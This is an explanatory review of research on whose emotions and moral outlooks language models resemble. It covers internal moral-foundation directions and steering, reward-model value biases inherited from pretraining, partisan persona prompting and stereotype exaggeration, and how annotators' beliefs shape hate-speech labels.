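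With negative emotions, the order of Llama-3.1-8B's average ratings flipped in 20% of groups, the highest rate in the study. The headline claim that emotions reverse up to 20% of binary moral judgments comes from this result, even though it measures the order of average ratings within a group. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the order flipped in only 3% to 4% of groups. Some flips may have had nothing to do with emotion, because the main comparison has no version with a neutral phrase added. Saim and Jiang also report that the gap between good and bad reasons narrowed in 18% to 58% of groups, but that range means little because random variation alone would narrow the gap about half the time.

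They conclude that people don't show these systematic shifts, but their evidence comes from four people who rated 100 of the Reddit situations and never took the flip test. On average, these four rated acts slightly more acceptable with both positive emotions (by 0.20 points) and negative ones (by 0.25), but negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. Each person also rated all three versions of every situation and may have tried to be consistent, while the models rated each version separately. Even if these four are typical, only the more easily swayed models clearly differ from people, because GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as small as the four raters' shifts.

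## How training produces these differences

A model can pick up a group's outlook from the text it is first trained on, from the people or other models that write and rate example answers, and from the developer's written rules on values and tone. A base model has been trained only on the initial text, so comparing it with its instruction-tuned version shows what later training changed.

### Moral foundations inside a model

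*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison by looking inside 14 open models. They were seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and their instruction-tuned versions.

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Yu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that goes with each moral foundation. They started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had GPT-5 mini write more, until they had over 200 for each foundation. They also had a similar number about acts that break a convention without being immoral. They ran every vignette through the model and recorded the activations at its last word. For a set $A$ of loyalty vignettes, say, and the set $B$ of merely unconventional acts, the loyalty direction at a given layer is

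$$v=\frac{\bar{h}_A-\bar{h}_B}{\lVert \bar{h}_A-\bar{h}_B\rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the average activations for the two sets. Dividing by the length of the difference gives every direction a length of 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, with averages of (3, 1) for loyalty and (1, 1) for unconventional acts. The difference is (2, 0), so the loyalty direction is (1, 0). A new text's loyalty score is how far its activations extend in that direction, so a text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5.

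Vignettes all have the same form, so a direction might reflect that form rather than a foundation such as loyalty. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, without giving the models the labels. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on the matching direction than non-moral posts. The base models must have learned these distinctions from text alone.

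The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest directions, a random post about a moral foundation outscored a random non-moral post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the non-moral posts typically scored higher in a third of the layers.

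The effect of instruction tuning varied by model. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 standard deviations and for purity in Mistral-7B by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, it weakened the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Yu and colleagues measured both versions of each model at the layer that worked best for the base version, which favors the base version. This choice may explain part of Qwen's decline, although the tuned Qwen2.5 models usually did no better than the base models even when each was measured at its own best layer. The increase in Llama is more convincing because it appeared even though the comparison favored the base version.

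### Testing cause with activation steering

A direction might accompany moral content without affecting what the model does. Activation steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model works:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward the foundation and a negative one pushes it away. In the two-number example, steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes (2.5, 4) to (3, 4). Yu and colleagues had the model answer the MFQ-2 at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the usual size of a layer's activations.

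In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with the strength of the steering. The effects were small in some models. Based on the reported slopes, the strongest steering raised scores by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and by about 0.08 in its base version. Performance on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the higher scores didn't come from damage to the model's general abilities.

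This is good evidence that the directions affect the answers, but the result is less specific than "68 of 70" suggests. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest acceptable line, and they don't report how often a random direction would have passed. They also report only the score for the foundation they steered toward, so a direction that made a model agree more with every moral statement would pass for all five foundations.

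The last problem is most serious for loyalty and authority, which none of the 14 models separated well from each other. In 12 of the models, fairness was also closer to authority than to care, which doesn't fit moral foundations theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that morality has several irreducible parts over the theory that it all comes down to harm. But separate directions in a model don't show that people have separate mental mechanisms, since a model would probably also have separate directions for golf and fishing.

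### Why a loyalty direction doesn't show how much loyalty counts

A model has to distinguish loyalty from other subjects to predict both patriotic speeches and essays that mock patriotism, whatever moral views its own answers express. Similarly, a historian with no religious beliefs can recognize an appeal to purity in a sermon. The method also gives every direction the same length, so a direction doesn't show how much weight the model gives that foundation when it judges an act.

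Some of what the method finds may not concern morality. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features, to see what the directions consist of. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the features they linked to authority included company hierarchies, safety guidelines and job titles such as "assistant professor". They could not confidently link any features to loyalty.

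The experiment also doesn't compare the models with any group. In the closest test to such a comparison, the researchers steered models away from authority and toward care, then asked them to place themselves between "very liberal" and "very conservative". Since conservatives rely more on authority than liberals do, the models should have moved toward the liberal end, but only four of the 14 did. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning suppresses political self-description, and several tuned models hardly moved. But tuning can't explain why four of the seven base models moved toward the conservative end. The same steering worked better on a questionnaire about general values such as tradition and benevolence, where 76% of the changes went in the predicted direction.

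To show that a model weighs loyalty as conservatives do, researchers would have to compare its judgments with those of conservatives in cases where loyalty conflicts with something else.

### What the training text contributes

Yu and colleagues' results show that a model can learn moral distinctions from text, but not that the text gave it the outlook of a particular group. Explanations of that kind, such as He and colleagues' for the liberal lean on COVID-19, are still conjecture. Testing one would require training the same model on different mixtures of text.

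Reward models provide better evidence that differences in values between companies' models begin in pre-training. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. Earlier work had found this contrast even between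 two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. The Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first, and the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first.

The same split between achievement and relationships appeared in base versions of Gemma and Llama, before any human had rated their answers. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference surprisingly durable. Choosing a representative group of raters therefore wouldn't be enough to make a reward model representative.

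The results for moral foundations are less clear. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse when the question asks for the worst thing ever. The difference reversed for care but not for authority, loyalty or purity, so those three may reflect a general preference for certain words. Christian and colleagues also traced only the split between achievement and relationships back to the base models.

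### Example answers and the people who rate them

Developers usually train the base model on example answers before any rating takes place. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this training changed the stances of small Llama and Qwen models on subjects such as immigration. One set of examples, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral answers. Training a Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. A model can thus learn how to respond to political questions from another company's chatbot. Training the same Llama model on another set, Alpaca, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

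Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on human or AI preferences between answers and report that this rarely changed the models' stances much. Their figures for abortion fit this conclusion better than those for climate change, where two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27. They say stances changed little because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset usually take nearly the same position. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took different positions, preference training changed the models' stances. They measured only stances, so the experiment does not show whether emotional tone is set at the same stage.

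Who the raters are can matter too. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers' emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated it 44% higher than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, while politics made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

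Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings. Those trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The effect is real but small, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. Keeping every rating when people disagreed reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's rating.

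Training can magnify a preference that raters share. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on fine-tuning models to people's preferences, training amplified the traits people had rewarded and made answers longer. If raters slightly prefer a pleasant answer to a blunt one, the finished model could be much more pleasant than the raters are.

But Ali and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Their study shows that raters' backgrounds can affect a model, but it doesn't cover the people who rate answers for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Without data on those raters, the idea that commercial chatbots lean liberal because their raters do is a guess.

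### The developer's written rules

Developers also write down how a model should behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. Written principles could affect both tone and moral judgment. For example, developers might write that a model should stay calm with an angry user or present several sides of a moral dispute.

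The evidence that these documents cause the measured differences is weak. Kirgis predicted that Constitutional AI would make Anthropic's models respond more strongly to fairness and loyalty than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did give low loyalty ratings, which fits that part of the prediction, but the companies also differ in their training text, example answers and raters. To isolate a document's effect, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, changing only the relevant passage.

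### Whether later training flattens emotion

Pagan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were easier to detect, but this does little to support He and colleagues' suspicion that developers trained models to sound optimistic, because ease of detection is a poor measure of emotion. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were relatively hard to detect, yet they were among the models that differed from people in the most categories of topic and emotion words.

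Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, compared base and tuned models more directly. They gave models tasks, some impossible, and repeatedly told the models their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B had reached a frustration rating of at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

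To find out where the frustration came from, researchers had base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same unfinished replies. The base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Tuning raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. The openings were paraphrases of Gemma's frustrated replies, which may have made frustrated continuations somewhat more likely from Gemma. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that later training always flattens emotion.

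The same study shows how easily a developer can remove an emotion from a model's replies. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of replies, one calm and one frustrated, and the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%.

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training seems to have made the tone quieter but not more cheerful. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed directions for 171 emotion words from stories the model had written, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations. Just before the model replied to a user, its activations were closer to "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" than the base model's, and further from "exuberant", "playful" and "spiteful". The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions.

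The drop in spite and exuberance is a kind of flattening, since both are intense emotions. But the increase in gloom is the opposite of the optimism that He and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. The two results are compatible because they concern different companies' models, and because Sofroniew and colleagues measured activations before a reply, while He and colleagues measured the tone of finished tweets.

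A model with a flat tone may still represent the missing emotions internally. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), instruction tuning slightly increased the number of units in Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished one emotion from the others. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model grouped texts by emotion more clearly after tuning, but a Gemma model did so less clearly. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found only small changes, all below thresholds set in advance.

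If the representations survive, steering might restore the missing anger. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted a model's activations toward joy or anger, and three people who didn't know which was which agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. Weaker steering might have worked better, but this attempt produced nothing like the coherent anger in people's tweets about mask mandates.

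## Instructing a model to speak for a group

The easiest way to change whose outlook a model's text resembles is persona prompting, which means telling the model to write or answer as a member of a particular group. He et al. call this "steering", but unlike activation steering, it changes only the prompt.

They gave instruction-tuned models prompts such as "Compose a tweet about [topic] from a conservative viewpoint", or versions that named liberals, Democrats or Republicans. Such a prompt can fail in three ways. The tweets may not change, they may change without becoming more like the named group's, or they may become more like the named group's but still resemble its opponents' more.

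### Writing as a liberal or a conservative

He and colleagues compared each model's alignment scores under the liberal and conservative prompts to see whether the tweets changed. The scores differed for most of the 12 instruction-tuned models but were almost identical for nearly all the base models. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have changed the base models' tweets.

For 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the emotions in tweets about COVID-19 became more like those of the group named in the prompt. But asking for either a liberal or a conservative tweet brought these models closer to both groups. He and colleagues suggest that any political label makes a model write more like people who argue about politics. Asking for a tweet by "someone who follows politics closely" would test this, but they didn't use such a prompt. On abortion, most models also moved closer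 to the named group, but by less, and some hardly changed.

On COVID-19, all 12 models' tweets were closer in emotion to liberals' than to conservatives', whichever party the prompt named, and by about the same margin as before. Nearly all the models stayed below the partisan baseline, and GPT-3.5 was still the least like either party.

The invented example from earlier shows how a persona can help without removing a lean. There, a cheerful model scored 0.55 with group A and 0.56 with group B, and the groups scored 0.89 with each other. Suppose a prompt to write as a member of group A changes the model's mix of emotions to 30% anger, 20% fear and 50% optimism. Its scores rise to 0.81 with A and 0.82 with B. The model is now much closer to A, but it is still slightly closer to B, and both scores are below the 0.89 baseline.

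He and colleagues conclude that the lean is deeply entrenched and that persona prompts can't remove it. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried only ten short prompts for each type of model. Some of these asked for a tweet that emphasized a party's "values" or "principles", which invites a statement of ideology rather than a typical supporter's tweet. None of the prompts included examples of real tweets.

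### Is an angry conservative a stereotype?

The conservative prompts improved alignment on COVID-19 much more than the liberal ones did. He et al. suggest that the liberal prompts had less room to help because the models were already closer to liberals. But nearly all the models were below the partisan baseline for alignment with both groups, so the liberal prompts still had plenty of room to help.

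The tweets about mask mandates suggest a better explanation, which is that the models have an implicit bias associating conservatives with negative feelings. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model were about as optimistic when writing as liberals as they were by default, but they expressed more negative emotions and more condemnation when writing as conservatives. He and colleagues take this as evidence of the bias.

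The conservative prompts may instead have corrected a default that was too positive for either party. He and colleagues report that these prompts brought the models' mix of emotions closer to people's. A caricature would have shown more anger than conservatives really expressed.

Both readings can be right. Liberals' own tweets were also much angrier than the models' default tweets, yet the models' tweets stayed cheerful when the prompt was liberal. A model that adds anger only when it writes as a conservative does associate anger with conservatives, but on this topic the association made its conservative tweets more accurate, and the larger error was in its liberal tweets.

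### Moral arguments fitted to a party

An earlier experiment found that a political label also changes which moral concerns a model emphasizes. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave models 3,000 short scenarios and had them explain, as a liberal or a conservative, why the conduct was moral or immoral. Simmons then used three published word lists to count the words associated with each moral foundation. For example, if care made up 40% of these words in the liberal explanations and 35% in the conservative ones, the label's effect on care would be 5 percentage points.

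Graham, Haidt and Nosek's findings about people predict more care and fairness from the liberal prompts and more loyalty, authority and purity from the conservative ones. Simmons tested four models on five foundations with three word lists, which gives 60 effects. Of these, 49 went in the predicted direction, and the other 11 were smaller than one percentage point. One of the models was OPT-30B, a base model from Meta, so base models can respond to a political label, although those in He and colleagues' experiment hardly did.

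The 60 effects are not independent evidence, because the three lists scored the same texts and the five foundations' shares add up to 100%. If the share for care rises, the share for at least one other foundation must fall. Simmons also counted praise and condemnation together, so a sentence mocking obedience could count as an appeal to authority.

Larger models tended to show stronger effects. The correlation between model size and effect strength was 0.69 across five sizes of OPT, but only 0.23 among the GPT-3 models. All these models are now obsolete. A more lasting limitation is that Simmons checked only the direction of each difference, not whether it was as large as the difference between real liberals and conservatives.

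*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), a study of models' internal activations, has the same limitation. The researchers had eight models respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured how closely each model connected pairs of contrasts, such as soft–hard and good–bad. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, connected "hard" with "good" more strongly as a conservative than as a liberal. The researchers also trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across all pairs of contrasts, the differences between the two personas correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the two sets of texts.

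This is good evidence that the personas draw on real differences in how the two sides use words. But a correlation doesn't measure how large those differences are. It would be the same if the personas doubled every difference between liberals and conservatives.

### Overstating real differences

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the differences directly in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They used ten questions from a long-running survey of American voters, in which Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale for each question, on subjects such as abortion and defense spending. They asked six models to place the two parties on the same scales.

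On health insurance, 1 means that the government should cover all medical costs and 7 means that people should pay through private insurance. The average answers were:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where party supporters placed themselves | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 |
| Where survey respondents placed the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed the parties | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 |

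Their measure of exaggeration, γ, compares the error about Republicans with the real gap between the parties:

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{predicted Republican average}-\text{actual Republican average}}{\text{actual Republican average}-\text{actual Democratic average}}$$

A γ of 0 would mean no exaggeration. For GPT-3.5, γ is (6.9 − 4.9)/1.8, or 1.11, so the model overshot by slightly more than the distance between the parties. For the survey respondents, it is 0.13. Over all ten questions, the models' average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people.

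These averages are sensitive to single questions because γ can become very large when the parties barely differ. On women's rights, the real gap was only about 0.3 points, and even the human respondents had a γ of 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls from 0.44 to 0.13, while GPT-3.5's stays at about 1.5. So the models' tendency to exaggerate doesn't depend on this question, and the difference between models and people is larger without it.

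Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate. A party's politicians can be more extreme than its voters, and the models were asked about the party. People who answered the same question exaggerated less, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The survey data also cover several decades, so a model that correctly described today's more polarized parties would seem to exaggerate compared with voters, and with voters' guesses, from when the parties were closer together.

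Jeoung and colleagues also had the models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for each party, and compared their answers with those of 716 Democrats and Republicans. The models exaggerated less on this questionnaire, and less consistently. GPT-3.5's average γ was 0.27, compared with 1.66 on the political questions. GPT-4 overstated Republicans' concern for loyalty (γ = 2.14) and authority (γ = 1.25), but didn't exaggerate the party difference on care or fairness in the same way.

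Warning a model about stereotypes can make it stereotype less. Jeoung and colleagues used a second measure, which rises when a model attributes to a party an answer that sets it apart from the other party but that few of its supporters give. On the political questions, GPT-4 scored 115 by default and between 25 and 33 when the researchers warned it about stereotyping, asked for its reasons or had it revise its answer. The survey answers themselves scored 18.

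Jeoung and colleagues had models describe the parties from outside. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models instead took on partisan personas, and their endorsement of persuasive political content became markedly more polarized than with a neutral persona. Real partisans are presumably also more polarized than neutral people, so the models exaggerated only if they were more polarized than real partisans.

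### Outsiders' portraits and missing variety

A persona can also misrepresent a group by sounding like an outsider's idea of it. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) covers 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Of the 3,200 people recruited, some answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of each group.

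One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. The researchers compared the answers using six measures of similarity for each of four models, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of the comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern persisted for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, but mostly not for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

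Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because online text seldom identifies its author's race, gender or disability. When a text mentions an identity, someone outside that group may well have written it. As evidence, replacing "a Black man" in prompts with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought answers closer to what Black participants had written about themselves. The names helped less for White men and women.

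The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories the researchers used to sort responses. When writing as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while the non-binary participants mentioned using different pronouns and described disagreements over who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4 incoherent, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

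Wang and colleagues call this flattening and attribute it to a training objective that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful. If 60% of writers would continue a sentence one way and 40% another, a model scores best on the standard objective by assigning those same probabilities, and sampling from that model would reproduce the variety. Instruction tuning, which all four models had undergone, is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that it made the GPT models especially flat.

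Newer models still have the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those GPT-5-mini and a Gemini model gave when playing survey respondents. On interest in politics, the most common answer made up 35% of people's responses, 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. On whether immigrants make a country a better place, the figures were much closer, at 27%, 33% and 28%. Gemini also expressed 0.81 standard deviations less support for loyalty to the country's leaders than people did, while GPT-5-mini's average was close to people's.

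Giving a model several facts about a person doesn't reliably help either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two open models predict over 70,000 answers that Americans had given to the World Values Survey. Detailed personas didn't clearly improve the predictions overall and often made them worse. They hardly affected most questions, but caused large distortions for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

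### Personas in moral disputes

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested how personas affect judgments of blame. They chose 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on which human judges had been evenly divided. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the roles of 500 invented people who differed in age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. In these roles, the models rated who was at fault on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the others).

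Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Left-wing libertarian personas blamed the storyteller least, and right-wing authoritarian ones most. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. When personas that disagreed debated each other, left-wing libertarians made more emotional appeals, while authoritarians relied more on credibility and authority.

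Liu and colleagues point out that many of these patterns match findings in psychology. Answers based on stereotypes would match those findings too, since stereotypes usually exaggerate real differences. The Reddit data don't record the judges' politics or personalities, so Liu and colleagues couldn't compare a conservative persona's verdicts with those of actual conservatives.

Other features of the prompt affected the ratings. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.30 when it spoke as the storyteller and 1.82 when it spoke as the opponent. Reversing the order of the two options moved Llama 4 Maverick's average from 2.71, which leans toward blaming the storyteller, to 3.05, which is neutral. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that open models with political personas gave inconsistent answers when they took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire repeatedly. A small difference between two personas may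 therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or chance rather than anything the model has learned about the groups.

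## Whose judgment models follow when they detect hate speech

Models that screen posts for hate speech usually give each post a label or score without indicating whose standards it reflects. Those standards come largely from the annotators whose labels developers use to train and test the models. Annotators often disagree, and their beliefs predict part of the disagreement.

### Annotators' beliefs and their labels

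*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of what Americans find offensive or racist. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but insulted no group. The table gives the correlations between the participants' answers and their ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

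| | Rating anti-Black posts as racist | Rating African American English posts as racist | Rating posts with swearwords as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

People who thought hate speech harms its targets rated the anti-Black posts as more racist (0.53), and people who wanted no limits on offensive speech rated them as less racist (−0.47). Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

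The link with racist beliefs is so strong partly because the questions and the posts cover some of the same views. The questionnaire measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts makes light of anti-Black racism. People rarely call a statement racist if they agree with it. The result still matters for moderation, because an annotator who agrees with such posts will tend to label them harmless.

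Sap and colleagues describe the associations as strong, but racist beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings of the African American English posts, compared with about 33% for the anti-Black posts. The second study supports the finding on dialect somewhat better. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, which is closer to how developers build training data. Conservatives rated the African American English posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

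### Moral concerns in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive English-language social media comments were. Each person rated about 40 comments and then completed the MFQ-2, the revised moral foundations questionnaire. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports average offensiveness ratings by region on a scale from 0 to 4. They were lowest in Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries, at 0.80, and highest in Arab countries, at 1.19. But region and country together accounted for only 3.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%.

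Two moral concerns, care and purity, explained part of the difference between regions. Within countries, people who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values play a crucial role, but the effect of care is modest. Each point on the questionnaire accounts for about a third of the gap between the highest and lowest regions. Some of the effect may come from how people use rating scales, since someone who tends to pick high numbers will score high on care and rate more comments as offensive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same habit would raise people's scores on the other four moral foundations, which didn't explain the regional differences.

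People with similar moral profiles also don't reliably label alike. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six groups with similar questionnaire answers and divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.46 for one group, close to 1 for four groups and 0.75 for the remaining one. When they grouped people by region instead, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.36. Similarly, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* that demographic traits improve predictions of people's hate-speech labels only under certain conditions.

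Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, the kind that hate-speech rules mostly concern. Results for individual comments are less reliable, because with as few as three raters per region, one person could change a region's verdict.

### A personal view or a written rule

Whether such disagreement counts as error depends on the instructions annotators were given. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, so two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

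To show how much annotators' instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
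| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the group that gave personal views, most labels were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, only slightly less than the observed 74%.

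The short definition made no clear difference, and people who received it seem to have relied on their own views. The international data are consistent with this, since regional differences were somewhat smaller but still present among the half of participants who received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language.

Detailed rules get annotators to agree, but they don't make the labels neutral. Twenty people can consistently apply a rule that most of the public would reject. Whoever writes the rules chooses the standards instead of the annotators, with the advantage that others can read the rules and object. Rules also leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment. Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets are biased against African American English even though their annotators had detailed definitions.

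A company that wants to enforce its own policy would try to fix disagreement between annotators, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful would report it as a result. Problems arise when a developer collects personal views and then treats the most common one as the correct answer.

### From an annotator's view to a moderation decision

Before a moderation system can remove a post, its developers select posts for annotators to label, recruit the annotators and write their instructions. They usually reduce each post's labels to a majority vote and train a model on the result. Someone then sets the threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. One group's outlook can enter at any of these steps, and later steps can magnify it.

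The following example is invented. Suppose that the public consists of two equally large groups, and that a certain kind of post seems hateful to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Half the public therefore finds it hateful. If the developer recruits 30% of the annotators from A and 70% from B, each annotator has a 38% chance of calling the post hateful. The chance that at least two of three annotators do so is

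$$3(0.38)^2(0.62)+(0.38)^3\approx 0.32$$

A model trained on many posts of this kind would learn to score them at about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would leave all of them up, although half the public finds them hateful. If the developer had recruited 70% of the annotators from A and 30% from B, the score would be about 0.68 and the system would remove them all. The two panels differ by 24 percentage points in how often a single annotator objects. The majority vote widens that gap to about 35 points, and the threshold widens it to 100 points in the share of these posts removed.

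A large language model can moderate content from a prompt, without labels collected for the task. But people's ratings may have shaped its earlier training, and someone still has to write the prompt and decide how to use its answers.

He and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a liberal-aligned model might flag a comment that wearing a mask is a personal choice, while a conservative-aligned model would not. The result would probably depend heavily on the instruction the models were given. If a platform asked only whether the comment was acceptable, the models' leanings could decide the answer. But both models should leave the comment up under a rule against hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for their race, religion or any similar trait.

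### Which people's labels models resemble

In 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political leanings from language models' training text into their hate-speech detection. The same year, *NLPositionality*, by Santy and colleagues, examined datasets and models for detecting hate speech and judging social acceptability. According to a summary by Davani and colleagues, the labels and outputs were closest to the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Both studies predate current models.

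Sap and colleagues also ran a small test on Google's Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference just missed statistical significance. For posts in African American English, the scores matched women's ratings better than men's and were closer to the ratings of people who believe in a single correct way to use English.

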